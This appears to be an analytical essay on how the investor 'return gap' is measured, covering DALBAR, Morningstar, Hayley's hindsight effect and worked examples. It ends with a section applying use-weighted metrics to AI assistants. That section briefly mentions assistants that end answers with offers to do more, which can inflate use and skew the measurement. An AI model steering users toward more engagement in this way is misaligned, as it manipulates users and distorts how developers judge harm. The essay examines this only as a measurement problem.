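Ptak is less careful when converting the gap into dollars. At 9.9% a year, the original $13.6 trillion would have grown to nearly $35 trillion, but the funds ended the decade with $29.7 trillion. Investors had withdrawn about $1.4 trillion more than they put in, and Ptak attributes the remaining $3.8 trillion or so to "timing-related effects". But this figure includes growth that the withdrawn money would have earned if left invested. Suppose a fund earns 10% every year for ten years, and someone withdraws $100 after the first year. That money would have grown to $236 by the end. Under Ptak's method, $100 of the difference would count as a withdrawal and the other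 $136 as a timing effect, although the fund's return gap is zero.

### DALBAR's larger gap

DALBAR has published *Quantitative Analysis of Investor Behavior* every year since 1994. Financial advisers can buy an edition with their own name on the cover to give to clients. The 2016 edition put the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 8.19% a year over the 20 years to 2015, and the return of the average investor in equity funds, which hold shares, at 4.67%, a gap of 3.52 percentage points. Morningstar estimated a gap of 0.74 points for US equity funds over the ten years to 2015.

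Part of the difference arises because Morningstar compares investors with the funds they owned, while DALBAR compares them with the S&P 500. David Blanchett, a researcher at Morningstar, objected to DALBAR's comparison in Advisor Perspectives' *Testing DALBAR’s Claims About Mutual Fund Investors* (2017). The index has no running costs and leaves out some of what the funds hold. DALBAR's equity category includes international and emerging-market funds, so its gap partly reflects how American shares did against foreign ones. This may help explain why the gap varies so much from year to year. It was 8.48 points in 2024 and 0.72 points in 2025 (DALBAR, 2026).

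The bigger dispute is about how DALBAR calculates the investor's return. In the glossary of DALBAR's *Quantitative Analysis of Investor Behavior* (2014), the first step is to express investors' profit as a percentage of "the net of the sales, redemptions and exchanges", which roughly means the money they paid in minus the money they took out. The next is to find the yearly rate that would compound to that percentage. Critics read this as

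(1 + profit ÷ total deposits)^(1/n) − 1

where total deposits means the opening balance plus everything added later, minus any withdrawals. The formula ignores when people paid the money in, so it treats every deposit as if it had been there from the first day.

Suppose a fund earns a steady 10% a year for two years. An investor deposits 100 at the start and another 100 after the first year. The first deposit grows to 121 and the second to 110, so she ends with 231, a profit of 31. Her internal rate of return is 10%, which is correct because the fund earned the same return each year and she couldn't have timed her deposits badly. Dividing her profit by the 200 she deposited gives 15.5% over two years, or about 7.5% a year, which would make her appear to have fallen 2.5 points behind the fund.

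The error grows over longer periods. In Advisor Perspectives' *Investors Do Not Underperform their Investments*, the economist Michael Edesess imagines someone who invests $1,000 a month for 20 years and earns a steady 10% a year. He says the formula would put her return at 3.57%, but he made an arithmetic error. The formula gives about 5.7%, which is still more than four percentage points too low.

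The blogger Michael Wiener used real data on deposits to estimate the size of this effect in *Dalbar's Measure of Investor Underperformance is Wrong* (Michael James on Money, 2018). Between 1996 and 2015, new money increased the assets of equity funds by about 2.12% a year. Wiener assumed that this money arrived smoothly and that the market returned exactly 8.19% every year. Bad timing was impossible under these assumptions, but the formula still gave investors a return of only 5.90%, a gap of 2.29 points. Real returns were uneven, so we can't tell from this exactly how much of DALBAR's 3.52-point gap came from the formula, but it could be most of it.

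The formula can also overstate returns. If an investor starts with 200 in the steady fund and withdraws 100 after the first year, the formula gives a return of 14.9% a year, when she earned 10%. This matters for DALBAR's recent editions because equity fund investors have been withdrawing more than they deposit.

### Pfau's objection

Wade Pfau, a professor of retirement income, started the 2017 round of the dispute with an example in InvestmentNews' *Are we calculating investor underperformance in the right way?* (2017). In the example, he invests $10,000 in large American companies in January 1995 and has $75,423 by the end of 2016, a return of 9.62% a year. If the same growth is spread over the whole period from 1926 to 2016, his return falls to 2.25% a year. The market returned 10.04% a year over that period, so Pfau would appear to have trailed it by 7.79 percentage points, but only because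 the calculation includes the years before he invested.

He argues that DALBAR's comparison is a milder version of this. The best evidence is DALBAR's own figure for a hypothetical "systematic" investor, who invests $10,000 in equal monthly payments over 20 years, earns the return of the S&P 500, pays no fees and never makes a decision. By 2015 the investments were worth $21,884. DALBAR gave the return as 3.99% a year, which is 4.20 points below the index and also below the average investor's 4.67%. The 3.99% figure is right only if the whole $10,000 was invested on the first day. The internal rate of return on the monthly payments is about 7.3%.

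As a remedy, Pfau proposed that DALBAR either use an internal rate of return or compare real investors with the systematic investor. In that comparison, the average investor ended with more money, $24,894, which Pfau says sounds like good timing. It might be, or the average investor's money may have gone in earlier, which helps in a rising market.

Blanchett tried the first remedy with data on 60,488 funds from the end of 1990 to the end of 2016. Equity funds returned 8.69% a year and the average dollar invested in them earned 7.13%, so the gap was −1.56 points. The DALBAR comparison he was criticising had a gap of more than six points, although it used a different benchmark. Blanchett disclosed that working for Morningstar might bias him. His results also depended on the length of the period, since the average gap for equity funds over rolling five-year periods was only −0.32 points.

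Edesess had a second objection, which also applies to Morningstar. If fund investors as a group keep buying and selling at the wrong times, somebody else must keep trading with them at the right times, and he saw no evidence that such a group exists. Blanchett accepted that gains and losses from timing must balance across the whole market but pointed out that mutual funds are only part of it. He thought fund investors had probably timed their trades badly but admitted he didn't know who had gained.

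### DALBAR's replies

DALBAR's chief executive, Louis Harvey, rejected all of this. He told ThinkAdvisor that Pfau was measuring investments while DALBAR measured investors, and that DALBAR used the Securities and Exchange Commission's standard method for annual returns. He called the argument over the internal rate of return "silly".

In his reply to Blanchett, published by Advisor Perspectives, Harvey defined the investor's return as the difference between the net amount paid in and the current value, because this is what people see in their accounts. He said DALBAR did not offer the result as proof of bad timing. He attributed only about one point of the six-point gap to timing, in line with Morningstar, and the rest to delays in investing, withdrawals by people who needed cash, sales charges, fund expenses and trading costs. He also said Pfau had not bought the full report and had made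 an incorrect assumption about the calculation.

In a statement on its website responding to Edesess, DALBAR called the error "fictional". It said that it uses the actual balances in investors' accounts each month and that any claim to the contrary was false.

Accurate monthly balances would give an accurate profit, but the return also depends on what DALBAR divides that profit by, and here its published figures support its critics. In DALBAR's *Quantitative Analysis of Investor Behavior* (2023), a typical equity fund investor starts 2022 with $100,000, withdraws $2,150 and loses $20,711 over the year. DALBAR gives the return as −21.17%, which is the loss divided by $97,850, as if the investor had made every withdrawal on 1 January. If the withdrawals were spread evenly over the year, the internal rate of return would be about −20.95%. The difference is tiny over one year, but the 20-year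 figures that Pfau quotes fit the same formula. DALBAR could still be using an unpublished step. When Edesess asked for more detail, DALBAR told him that anything beyond its two-page description was proprietary.

Harvey is right that the report doesn't attribute the whole gap to timing. The 2016 edition attributed 1.5 points of its 3.52-point gap to voluntary behaviour, 0.79 to fund expenses, 0.68 to people needing cash and 0.54 to people lacking cash to invest. According to Pfau, it didn't explain how DALBAR had calculated these shares. The 0.54 looks far too small, since gradual investing alone put the systematic investor 4.20 points behind. DALBAR also encourages the interpretation that Harvey disowns, telling readers in its 2014 edition that investment results depend more on investors' behaviour than on fund performance.

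### A benchmark the investor could have reached

DALBAR rejects the internal rate of return because, as Clark (2022) points out in *QAIB Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, such measures leave out the time an investor spends out of the market, so they can't show what she missed. If someone keeps $90,000 in a savings account for 20 years and puts $10,000 in a fund, her internal rate of return covers only the $10,000. She may have lost far more by leaving the rest in the bank than she could have by mistiming her deposits.

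But to measure that loss, we have to know whether the investor already had the money. Suppose Ana and Ben each put $100 a month into the same fund for 20 years. Ana invests part of her wages as she earns them. Ben inherited $24,000 at the start and moves it into the fund from his bank account. Their deposits are identical, so DALBAR's formula gives them the same return, and so does the internal rate of return. Ben could have invested all $24,000 on the first day, so we can reasonably ask what his caution cost him. Ana couldn't have, because she hadn't earned the money yet. Wiener, in *Dalbar's Measure of Retail Investor Underperformance*, objects that DALBAR's method still counts cases like hers as poor timing.

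A benchmark therefore has to be a result that the person being measured could have achieved. It estimates the counterfactual, like the mark a student would have got without her assistant. Comparing Ana's return with that of a lump sum invested 20 years ago is like comparing the student's mark with that of someone who started the course a year earlier. Data on a fund's total deposits don't distinguish investors like Ana from investors like Ben, so they can't show how much investors as a group lost by waiting.

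Ana could have bought a cheap fund that tracks the S&P 500, so it is fair to compare her result with what the same monthly payments would have earned in that fund. This would show whether she chose a good fund, but not how her timing affected her return. To study timing, we have to compare her return with her own fund's return, as Morningstar does.

That comparison can produce a gap even when an investor makes no decisions about when to invest. DALBAR's systematic investor made none, but earned about 7.3% by the correct calculation while the index returned 8.19%, a gap of about −0.9 points. Morningstar's gap of −1.2 points isn't much larger, and *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 0.10 points of the previous year's gap to poor timing.

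## Does the return gap show that investors lose money by bad timing?

An investor has bad timing if she tends to hold more of a fund before poor returns and less before good ones. Several academic studies used the return gap to measure how much this costs investors. Later work showed that a gap also appears when investors react to past returns, even if reacting costs them nothing on average. For broad groups of shares and funds, most of the gap seems to come from such reactions, though some investors may still lose a lot through bad timing.

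### Studies that found large losses

Trades between investors cancel out across the market, but companies also raise money from investors by issuing shares and return it through dividends and buybacks. *What Are Stock Investors’ Actual Historical Returns?* (Dichev, 2007) uses these payments to calculate a dollar-weighted return for investors as a group. Dichev inferred the payments from the market's total value and returns, much as Morningstar estimates the flows into each fund.

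Shares on the New York and American stock exchanges returned 9.9% a year from 1926 to 2002, but the average dollar invested earned 8.6%. The gap was far larger on NASDAQ, an exchange with many technology companies, where shares returned 9.6% a year from 1973 to 2002 and the average dollar earned 4.3%. Dichev concluded that the equity premium, the extra return for holding shares instead of safe assets, was probably lower than economists had thought.

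Friesen and Sapp (2007) made the same comparison for 7,125 US mutual funds between 1991 and 2004. According to CXO Advisory, a firm that summarises investment research, they found that poor timing cost investors 1.56% a year, and that withdrawals were generally worse timed than purchases. Investors in index funds, which track a market, had a smaller gap than investors in actively managed funds.

The losses looked even worse in hedge funds, private funds for institutions and wealthy people. In *Higher risk, lower returns*, Dichev and Yu (2011) estimated that investors earned 3 to 7 percentage points a year less than the funds did. By the end of 2008, the investors' dollar-weighted return was only slightly higher than the return on a risk-free asset.

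*Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns* (Hayley, 2014) collected these estimates, along with one for British funds by Clare and Motson. In the table below, a negative gap means that investors earned less. The table also shows how strongly the money investors put in was correlated with earlier and later returns.

| Investments | Period | Gap (points a year) | Correlation with earlier returns | Correlation with later returns |
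|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE and AMEX shares | 1926–2002 | −1.3 | 0.26 | −0.51 |
| NASDAQ shares | 1973–2002 | −5.3 | 0.57 | −0.28 |
| Shares on 19 international exchanges | 1973–2004 | −1.5 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| US mutual funds | 1991–2004 | −1.6 | not given | not given |
| UK mutual funds | 1992–2009 | −0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Hedge funds | 1980–2006 | −3.6 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

(The correlations use average returns over three years, or one year for the UK funds.)

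In every case with data, investors put in more money after good returns, a habit known as return chasing. For their timing to be bad, they would also have to put in more before poor returns. They did so in the three share markets, but hardly at all in the UK funds and hedge funds, even though those funds also had return gaps.

### Results that change with the dates

The first published challenge was about the data. Keswani and Stolin (2008), in *Dollar-weighted returns to stock investors*, split Dichev's 77 years of NYSE and AMEX returns into three periods. The gap was −1.8 points from 1926 to 1951, but investors then beat the market by 0.2 points from 1951 to 1977 and by 0.3 points from 1977 to 2002. Adding four years to the NASDAQ data reduced the NASDAQ gap from −5.3 to −2.9 points.

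Another problem with the international estimate was that Dichev's source, a financial database called Datastream, greatly expanded its coverage during the period. When a database adds companies, the recorded value of the market jumps without any return on the shares, and Dichev's method would count the jump as new money from investors. When Keswani and Stolin recalculated the UK gap with a more complete set of share prices, it changed from −1.1 points to +1.3.

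Morningstar's estimates for particular types of fund also vary a lot with the period measured. In Ptak's figures, investors in funds that specialise in one sector had a gap of −4.4 points over the ten years to 2022 and −1.2 points over the ten years to 2025. For alternative strategies, the gap went from −0.1 to −1.6 points when the ten-year window moved forward by one year. It would be odd for a measure of a stable habit to change so much between periods that share nine of their ten years.

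### How a gap can appear without a loss

Hayley's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even with perfect data. The dollar-weighted return, d, is a weighted average of the returns in each year:

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weight on year t is

wₜ = Pₜ ÷ (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ), where Pₜ = Aₜ ÷ (1 + d)^(t−1)

Here Aₜ is the amount invested at the start of year t, including any new deposit, and Pₜ is that amount discounted back to the start at the rate d. The weights add up to one, so a deposit that raises the weight on later years lowers the weight on earlier years, even though the investor has already earned those earlier returns.

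Suppose a fund either gains 50% or loses 20% each year, with equal probability, and one year's result doesn't help predict the next. Over two years, there are four equally likely paths. Carla and Dan each start with 100. After the first year, Carla adds 100 only if the fund gained, and Dan adds 100 only if it lost.

| Path | Fund's yearly return | Carla's final sum | Carla's gap | Dan's final sum | Dan's gap |
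|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, gain | 50% | 375 | 0 | 225 | 0 |
| Gain, loss | 9.5% | 200 | −9.5 | 120 | 0 |
| Loss, gain | 9.5% | 120 | 0 | 270 | +12.2 |
| Loss, loss | −20% | 64 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| Average | 12.3% | 189.75 | −2.4 | 189.75 | +3.1 |

Neither Carla nor Dan can forecast returns, although Carla looks like a poor investor and Dan a shrewd one. Each dollar they add has the same expected return of 15%, the average of +50% and −20%. On average, both pay in 150 and end with 189.75.

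Carla's gap reflects her bad luck but not her good luck. If the fund gains again after she adds her 100, the deposit earns 50, but her gap is zero because both years had the same return, so their weights make no difference. If the fund falls, the deposit loses 20 and her gap is −9.5 points, because the deposit cut the weight on the good first year from 42% to 29%. Dan's gap reflects only his good luck. It is large and positive when his deposit does well, and zero when it does badly.

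Hayley therefore divides the gap into two parts. The *timing effect* comes from money that investors move before unusually good or bad returns, which changes their expected wealth. The *hindsight effect* comes from money they move after such returns, which changes the measured gap but not their expected wealth.

Professionals can exploit the hindsight effect. Hayley cites work by Phalippou on private equity managers, who buy and later sell companies and often report an internal rate of return. A manager can raise this figure, without necessarily making clients any richer, by selling successful companies early and holding on to the failures. Handing back the cash early stops later, more ordinary returns from diluting the good early ones.

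Friesen and Sapp's own paper contained evidence for this explanation. As Hayley points out, they simulated funds with random returns and investors who invested more after good periods. The simulated investors also had a return gap, although they could not have timed their deposits well or badly on average.

Finding that return chasing explains a gap therefore doesn't show that the gap is a loss. Madhavan and Sobczyk (2019), in *Does Trading by ETF and Mutual Fund Investors Hurt Performance?*, examined all US mutual funds and ETFs and found that return chasing explained which funds had larger gaps. But funds with more return chasing should have larger gaps whether chasing hurts investors or only changes the weights.

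### Splitting the gap in two

A deposit raises the weight on later returns and lowers the weight on earlier ones at the same moment, so separating the two effects looks impossible. Hayley's solution is to rebuild history one step at a time:

1. Assume that every month had the same return, equal to the geometric mean for the whole period, and that nobody added or withdrew money. The dollar-weighted return then equals the time-weighted return.
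2. Put in the actual return for the first month, recalculate the dollar-weighted return and record the change.
3. Put in the actual deposit or withdrawal at the end of that month, recalculate and record the change.
4. Repeat the last two steps for every month in order.

When a deposit enters the calculation, all later months still have the same assumed return, so the deposit can't be well or badly timed. Any resulting change must come from the new weights on past returns. The changes from deposits and withdrawals add up to the hindsight effect. If money tended to arrive before poor months, that affects the result only when those months' actual returns replace the assumed one, so the changes from returns add up to the timing effect.

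Carla's gain followed by a loss illustrates the method. The calculation starts by assuming a 9.5% return in both years. Replacing the first year's return with the actual 50% gain raises the dollar-weighted return to 28.2%. Adding her deposit lowers it to 22.9%, a hindsight effect of −5.3 points. Replacing the second year's return with the actual loss lowers it to zero. The two changes from returns, +18.7 and −22.9 points, add up to a timing effect of about −4.2 points. The hindsight and timing effects sum to her gap of −9.5 points.

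For NYSE and AMEX shares, Hayley attributes −0.95 points of the −1.26-point gap to hindsight and only −0.21 to timing. (The parts don't quite add up because he converted monthly figures to annual ones.) Most of the hindsight effect comes from the early decades. In 1929, after several excellent years, investors put in new money worth 9.4% of what they held, which lowered the weight on those years. In 1931 and 1932, they took out about 7% a year after terrible returns, which raised the weight on those returns. Both reduced the dollar-weighted return, regardless of later returns. The new money of 1929 was also badly timed, since shares then collapsed, but over the whole 77 years such losses were largely offset by gains.

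An early deposit changes the weights of the years before it more than the weights of the years after it. If an investor's holdings grow steadily at the dollar-weighted rate for ten years, each year has a weight of 1/10. If she makes a deposit that doubles her holdings after the first year, that year's weight falls by about half, to 1/19, while the weight of each later year rises only to 2/19. If she instead doubles her holdings after the ninth year, the final year's weight rises to 2/11 and each of the others falls only slightly, to 1/11. A deposit near the end of the period can therefore produce a large timing effect.

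NASDAQ investors put in new money worth 8.6% of the market's value in 1999 and 13.7% in 2000, just before technology shares crashed. For the period ending in 2002, Hayley estimates a timing effect of −4.0 points and a hindsight effect of only −1.0, so his method can attribute a gap mainly to bad timing.

But the NASDAQ figure depends heavily on when the data end. If they continue to 2006, the timing effect shrinks to −1.8 points. Part of that change came from better returns after 2002. But when Hayley replaced those four years with average returns and no new money, the effect still shrank to −2.5 points, because the crash was no longer at the end of the period. One crash is also weak evidence of how badly investors usually time their money.

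The NYSE and AMEX result seems to conflict with the correlations in the earlier table, where investors put in less money before good returns (−0.51). Hayley traces this to a long upward trend in returns between 1926 and 2002. With such a trend, almost any early dividend looks like a mistake, because the money left before the best decades. Few people could have waited 77 years for those decades, and records going back to 1871 suggest the trend was almost unique to the period. Hayley's six ways of removing the trend cut the total gap by roughly half or more and left a timing effect between −0.12 and +0.04 points.

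### Bad timing where there was none

Hayley had studied whole stock markets, but Muñoz and Vicente (2018), in *Hindsight effect*, applied his method to each of 6,056 US equity funds between January 1990 and January 2016. The average gap was −1.80 percentage points a year, close to Friesen and Sapp's estimate. Muñoz and Vicente attributed 1.09 points of it to hindsight, but the remaining 0.71 still looked like a real cost to investors.

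Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, replied that most of the 0.71 was an artefact too. Muñoz and Vicente had started each fund's calculation from the average return it went on to earn. If a fund has done better than this average so far, it must do worse than it later, since otherwise the average would have been higher. Investors who chase returns put money in after good months, so they will appear to have put it in before bad ones, even if returns are random.

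On Carla's path with a gain and then a loss, the calculation started from 9.5% and gave a timing effect of −4.2 points. On the path with two gains, it would start from 50% and give no timing effect, so she would get no credit for adding money before an excellent year. Averaged over the four paths, her timing effect would be about −1.1 points out of a gap of −2.4, even though she can't forecast returns.

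To estimate the bias over longer periods, Hayley assumed that returns are random with variance σ² and that investors add a fraction b(r − μ) of the fund's value after each month, where r is that month's return, μ is the true average and b measures how strongly they chase returns. Over a long period, the expected gap is then approximately

−bσ²/2

The method correctly attributes −bσ²/3 of this gap to hindsight, but it attributes the other −bσ²/6 to timing, so a third of the gap looks like bad timing when there is none. In Hayley's simulations with typical volatility, the share wrongly attributed to timing was 42% over one year, 35% over four years and 31% over sixteen. A third of Muñoz and Vicente's 1.80-point gap is 0.60 points, which leaves only 0.11 of the 0.71 points they attribute to timing as possible evidence of a real loss.

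This correction depends on whether return chasing is strong enough to produce a gap that large. Hayley's simulations use b = 3, but he cites earlier research that puts the average nearer 0.3. With monthly volatility of 4%, a b of 0.3 would give a gap of about 0.3 points a year, far less than the one Muñoz and Vicente found. Hayley argues, plausibly, that a few funds with extreme inflows have a disproportionate effect on the average gap, but he doesn't estimate b from the funds in Muñoz and Vicente's sample. The correction is good evidence that 0.71 is too high and weaker evidence that the right answer is 0.11.

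He also finds it strange that finance researchers doubt that anyone can reliably beat the market, yet accept that large groups of investors reliably do much worse by accident. If fund investors' deposits did predict poor returns year after year, others could profit by doing the reverse.

### Morningstar's estimate

Fulkerson and colleagues have now applied the same argument to Morningstar's study. They used Morningstar's sample to examine the gap of −1.2 points it reported for 2015 to 2024, and concluded that poor timing cost investors only 0.10 points a year. An earlier draft examined 2013 to 2022, when Morningstar's gap was −1.7 points. According to CXO Advisory's *Don’t Mind the Gap?*, the draft put the cost of timing at 0.03 points.

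Riley (2026), one of the paper's four authors, explains the result in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* by imagining a world where every fund's performance is random. An investor who chased past returns there would tend to have a sizeable return gap, but her wealth would depend only on future returns, which her chasing couldn't affect. Riley doesn't claim that investors are good at timing. The paper found no significant gains from timing either, and its estimate applies to fund investors as a group.

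At Morningstar's latest fund return of 9.9% a year, a $10,000 investment would grow to about $25,700 in ten years. A cost of 0.10 points a year would reduce that sum by about $230, and a cost of 1.2 points would reduce it by about $2,700.

Morningstar does not appear to have answered the paper directly. Its next annual study, published three months after the paper in August 2026, used the same method. Despite his warnings about what the gap can show, Ptak still advises investors to narrow it by trading less, investing on a fixed schedule and holding fewer, broader funds. These habits may be sensible for other reasons, such as lower costs or less worry. But a narrower gap doesn't by itself make anyone richer, as Carla and Dan's identical average wealth shows.

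### How far to trust the split

Johnston, Hatem and Paul (2015) confirm in *Aggregation and Dollar-Weighted Returns Issues* that Dichev's results depend on the period chosen, but they call Hayley's way of separating hindsight from timing flawed. They argue that the gap depends mainly on how much money investors have at the start of the period compared with the end.

The return gap depends on how much money is in the fund when it gains or loses. Suppose a fund starts with $1 million, gains 50% in one year, receives another $98.5 million and then loses 20% the next. Its time-weighted return is 9.5% a year, but its dollar-weighted return is about −19%, because nearly all the money was there only for the loss. The gap would be the same whether the new investors were chasing the 50% gain or a large employer had just added the fund to its pension plan, but only in the first case would it reflect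 a response to past returns.

Hayley's own checks give this objection some support. His main calculation assumes that investors will neither add nor withdraw money in future. When he assumed instead that companies would keep paying out cash at their historical average rate, the timing effect for NYSE and AMEX shares shrank from −0.21 to −0.04 points and the hindsight effect grew from −0.95 to −1.15. When he subtracted the average payout from the data, the hindsight effect shrank to between −0.29 and −0.53 points. The size of the hindsight effect therefore depends a good deal on choices of method that have little to do with return chasing. The timing effect, which is the part that matters for investors' wealth, stayed small throughout.

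Muñoz and Vicente used the method despite the criticism. They say the problem arises in some extreme cases, and note that Johnston and colleagues offer no alternative.

Hayley's main point, that a return gap can't by itself prove that investors made costly decisions, doesn't depend on his exact split. The example of Carla and Dan shows this with arithmetic alone. How much investors lose by bad timing is less certain. For mutual funds, Hayley's rough correction and the published study by Fulkerson and colleagues, which covers a single decade, both suggest a loss of about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The NASDAQ crash shows that the loss can be much larger in a particular market and period.

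The argument also assumes that past returns don't predict future ones. If a fund's returns tend to fall after a good run, people who invest after good runs will lose money on average because of their timing. This could happen in hedge funds. CXO Advisory's *Actual Return Experience of Hedge Fund Investors* summarises a draft in which Dichev and Yu found that large inflows generally came before poor returns. They thought the main reason was that a fund with more money has to put it into less profitable investments. But the correlation between inflows and later returns across hedge funds as a whole was close to zero, so the effect may be confined to some funds.

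Researchers can avoid the hindsight problem by looking only at what happens after investors move their money. Frazzini and Lamont did this with switches between mutual funds. *Mutual Fund Switching Lowers Investors' Returns*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they found individual investors chose so badly that their switches could be used to predict future stock returns. This finding is better evidence of harm than a return gap because the decision comes before the return. However, it reflects which funds people choose as well as when they invest, so timing alone could still cost them little.

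### Losses that an average can hide

Some people can lose a lot even when the average cost is small. If a tenth of the money in a group of funds lost 5 points a year to bad timing and the rest gained 0.44 points, the average cost would be 0.10 points.

Muñoz and Vicente's results suggest that the costs do vary. Their timing estimates, before Hayley's correction, were much worse for small and young funds:

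| Funds | Total gap | Part attributed to timing |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −2.40 | −1.40 |
| Largest quarter | −1.22 | −0.17 |
| Youngest quarter | −4.01 | −2.12 |
| Oldest quarter | −1.89 | −0.25 |

If we subtract a third of each total gap, as Hayley suggests for the average, about 0.6 points of apparent bad timing remain in the smallest funds, 0.8 in the youngest, and none in the largest or oldest. These figures are rough, and the bias is somewhat greater for funds with short histories, but they may help explain why estimates differ. Muñoz and Vicente weight every fund equally, so a fund in the smallest quarter, averaging about $4 million, counts as much as one in the largest quarter, averaging about $1.8 billion, even though most of investors' money is in the large funds.

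They suggest that investors in larger and older funds have more information and therefore make better decisions. Luck may also matter, since a small fund can receive most of its money in a few months, and its investors' results then depend heavily on the returns that follow. To tell a habit of bad timing from bad luck, researchers would need to follow the same investors through many decisions, which they can't do with a fund's monthly totals because those don't identify individual investors.

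Fund totals can even make a single decision look like good timing in one fund and bad timing in another. Among the bitcoin ETFs that began trading in January 2024, investors in the Grayscale fund had a positive gap because many of them withdrew money soon after the launch, before bitcoin's price faltered. Ptak thinks some of this money probably went into the other new bitcoin funds. An investor who moved from Grayscale to the larger iShares fund would have helped make Grayscale's investors look skilful and could have made those in iShares look foolish, even though she had owned bitcoin the whole time.

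The average dollar in these funds did lose money by the middle of 2026. The hindsight effect doesn't change that, and a dollar-weighted return fairly describes what the money earned. But the return gap doesn't show that bad timing caused the shortfall, because it doesn't measure what the same investors could have expected if they had acted differently.

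## Which parts of the return-gap method carry over to AI assistants?

A dollar-weighted return gives more weight to periods when investors had more money in a fund. A developer could give more weight to periods when people used an assistant more. Suppose a user answers a well-being questionnaire every week and the developer's logs show how much she used the assistant. If yₜ is her well-being in week t and uₜ is her use in that week, her use-weighted well-being over n weeks is

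(u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ + … + uₙyₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Subtracting her plain average gives a counterpart to the return gap. A negative result means that she used the assistant more in her worse weeks, and a developer might conclude that it was harming her.

This translation is an original analogy, not an established method, and much of it breaks down.

| Investing in a fund | Using an assistant | Does the pairing hold? |
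|---|---|---|
| Money invested | Amount of use | Partly. Logs record use, but minutes, messages and days can give different answers. |
| The fund's return | The change in the user's outcome | Poorly. Many other things affect the outcome, and developers rarely measure it. |
| Buying and holding | A fixed pattern of use | No. Nobody can see how the same weeks would have gone with a different pattern. |

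One problem is the lack of a common unit. A rate of return makes sense for investors because they put in dollars and take out dollars, but a user puts in minutes and may get back a better mark, an earlier diagnosis or a calmer week. The unit used to measure use can also change the result. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, found that the number of days on which people used it predicted their later sleep quality and life satisfaction, but the number of messages they sent did not.

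The return-gap method also relies on a fund's published return, which shows what a sum left alone in the fund would have earned. No equivalent record shows what mark a student would have got without her assistant. Other people's marks are a poor substitute because their circumstances can differ from hers, just as a lump-sum investor is a poor benchmark for someone who saves from her wages.

The most serious problem is that an assistant can change the outcomes being measured. A fund earns the same return whether a small investor holds $100 or $200 of it, so her decisions don't affect the benchmark. But a user's well-being may depend on how much she used the assistant this week and in earlier weeks. The plain average of her well-being already includes those effects, so it doesn't show what her well-being would have been with a fixed pattern of use.

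This can make a harmful assistant look good. For example, a user might have a well-being score of 60 in the week she asks an assistant how to handle a quarrel with her brother. The advice is bad, and her score falls to 40 for the next two weeks, when she is too busy repairing the damage to use the assistant. Her use-weighted well-being is 60 and her plain average is 46.7, so the gap is +13.3 points even though the assistant caused the two bad weeks.

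The amount of use is also not entirely the user's decision. Li and colleagues point out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. An assistant that ends each answer by offering to do more can encourage more use and so increase its weight in the calculation.

### A gap from an assistant that does nothing

Use-weighting can mislead even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose a user's well-being each week is either 40 or 60, with equal probability, and one week's score doesn't help predict the next. The table below compares two habits over two weeks. One user uses the assistant a normal amount in the first week and triples that in the second if the first was bad. Another uses it three times as much during any bad week.

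| Well-being in weeks 1 and 2 | Plain average | Use-weighted, more use after a bad week | Use-weighted, more use during a bad week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40, 60 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 60, 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 51.25 | 47.5 |

The user who turns to the assistant after bad weeks has an average gap of +1.25 points, which is the hindsight effect that Hayley found in dollar-weighted returns. Her extra use in week 2 cuts the weight on a bad first week from a half to a quarter, but that week has already happened and her expected well-being in week 2 is still 50. Carla's gap in the investment example has the opposite sign because she added money after good results, while this user adds time after bad ones.

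The user who turns to the assistant during bad weeks has an average gap of −2.5 points because whatever made those weeks bad also led her to use it. The same selection problem arises when keen students choose to use an assistant, except that here the selection is among one person's weeks rather than among students.

More data reduces only one of these errors. Over a year of weekly scores, the hindsight effect in this example shrinks to about 0.1 points, while the selection gap grows to almost −5. In finance, the hindsight effect can persist because a deposit usually stays invested and changes the weight on every later period. An AI assistant's user may soon return to her normal use after a bad week, but if each bad week raised her use permanently, the effect would persist for her too.

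The arithmetic also shows why no refinement of the weights can solve the problem. For any one user, the gap equals

covariance of use and well-being ÷ average use

where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. The gap is therefore a correlation in different units. It can't show whether the assistant changed the user's well-being, her well-being changed her use, or something else changed both.

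Real users' feelings seem to affect how much they use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but their chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use did predict greater loneliness. The apparent direction of the effect therefore depended partly on which measure was used.

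### What studies of real use can show

The Ash study compares people with themselves. Its 1,284 participants rated their life satisfaction at 4.96 out of 10 when they started and 5.46 four weeks later. The paper acknowledges that, without a control group, the rise could be natural recovery or *regression to the mean*, in which people who signed up at an unusually bad moment drift back towards normal.

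A rough calculation shows that recovery from a temporary dip could account for the whole gain in life satisfaction. Starting scores explained only 28% of the variation in scores four weeks later, so individual scores varied a lot over time. If these people normally averaged about 6.0 but signed up during a dip to 4.96, we'd expect them to recover by about half a point with no help. An average of 6.0 is plausible for people seeking support, since the paper gives the average across countries as 6.7. Nobody measured their normal level, so Ash may still have helped.

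The sample also leaves out people who deleted Ash before week 4, including those who found it useless, because participants had to complete a questionnaire in the app at the start and again in week 4. Participants had also used Ash more than a random sample of its users had. Fund researchers avoid a similar error by including funds that closed. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company that develops Ash, which is another reason to want a controlled trial.

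The study is some evidence against large harms. Participants left home slightly more often and showed no increase in inflated beliefs about their own abilities, although they might have improved more without Ash.

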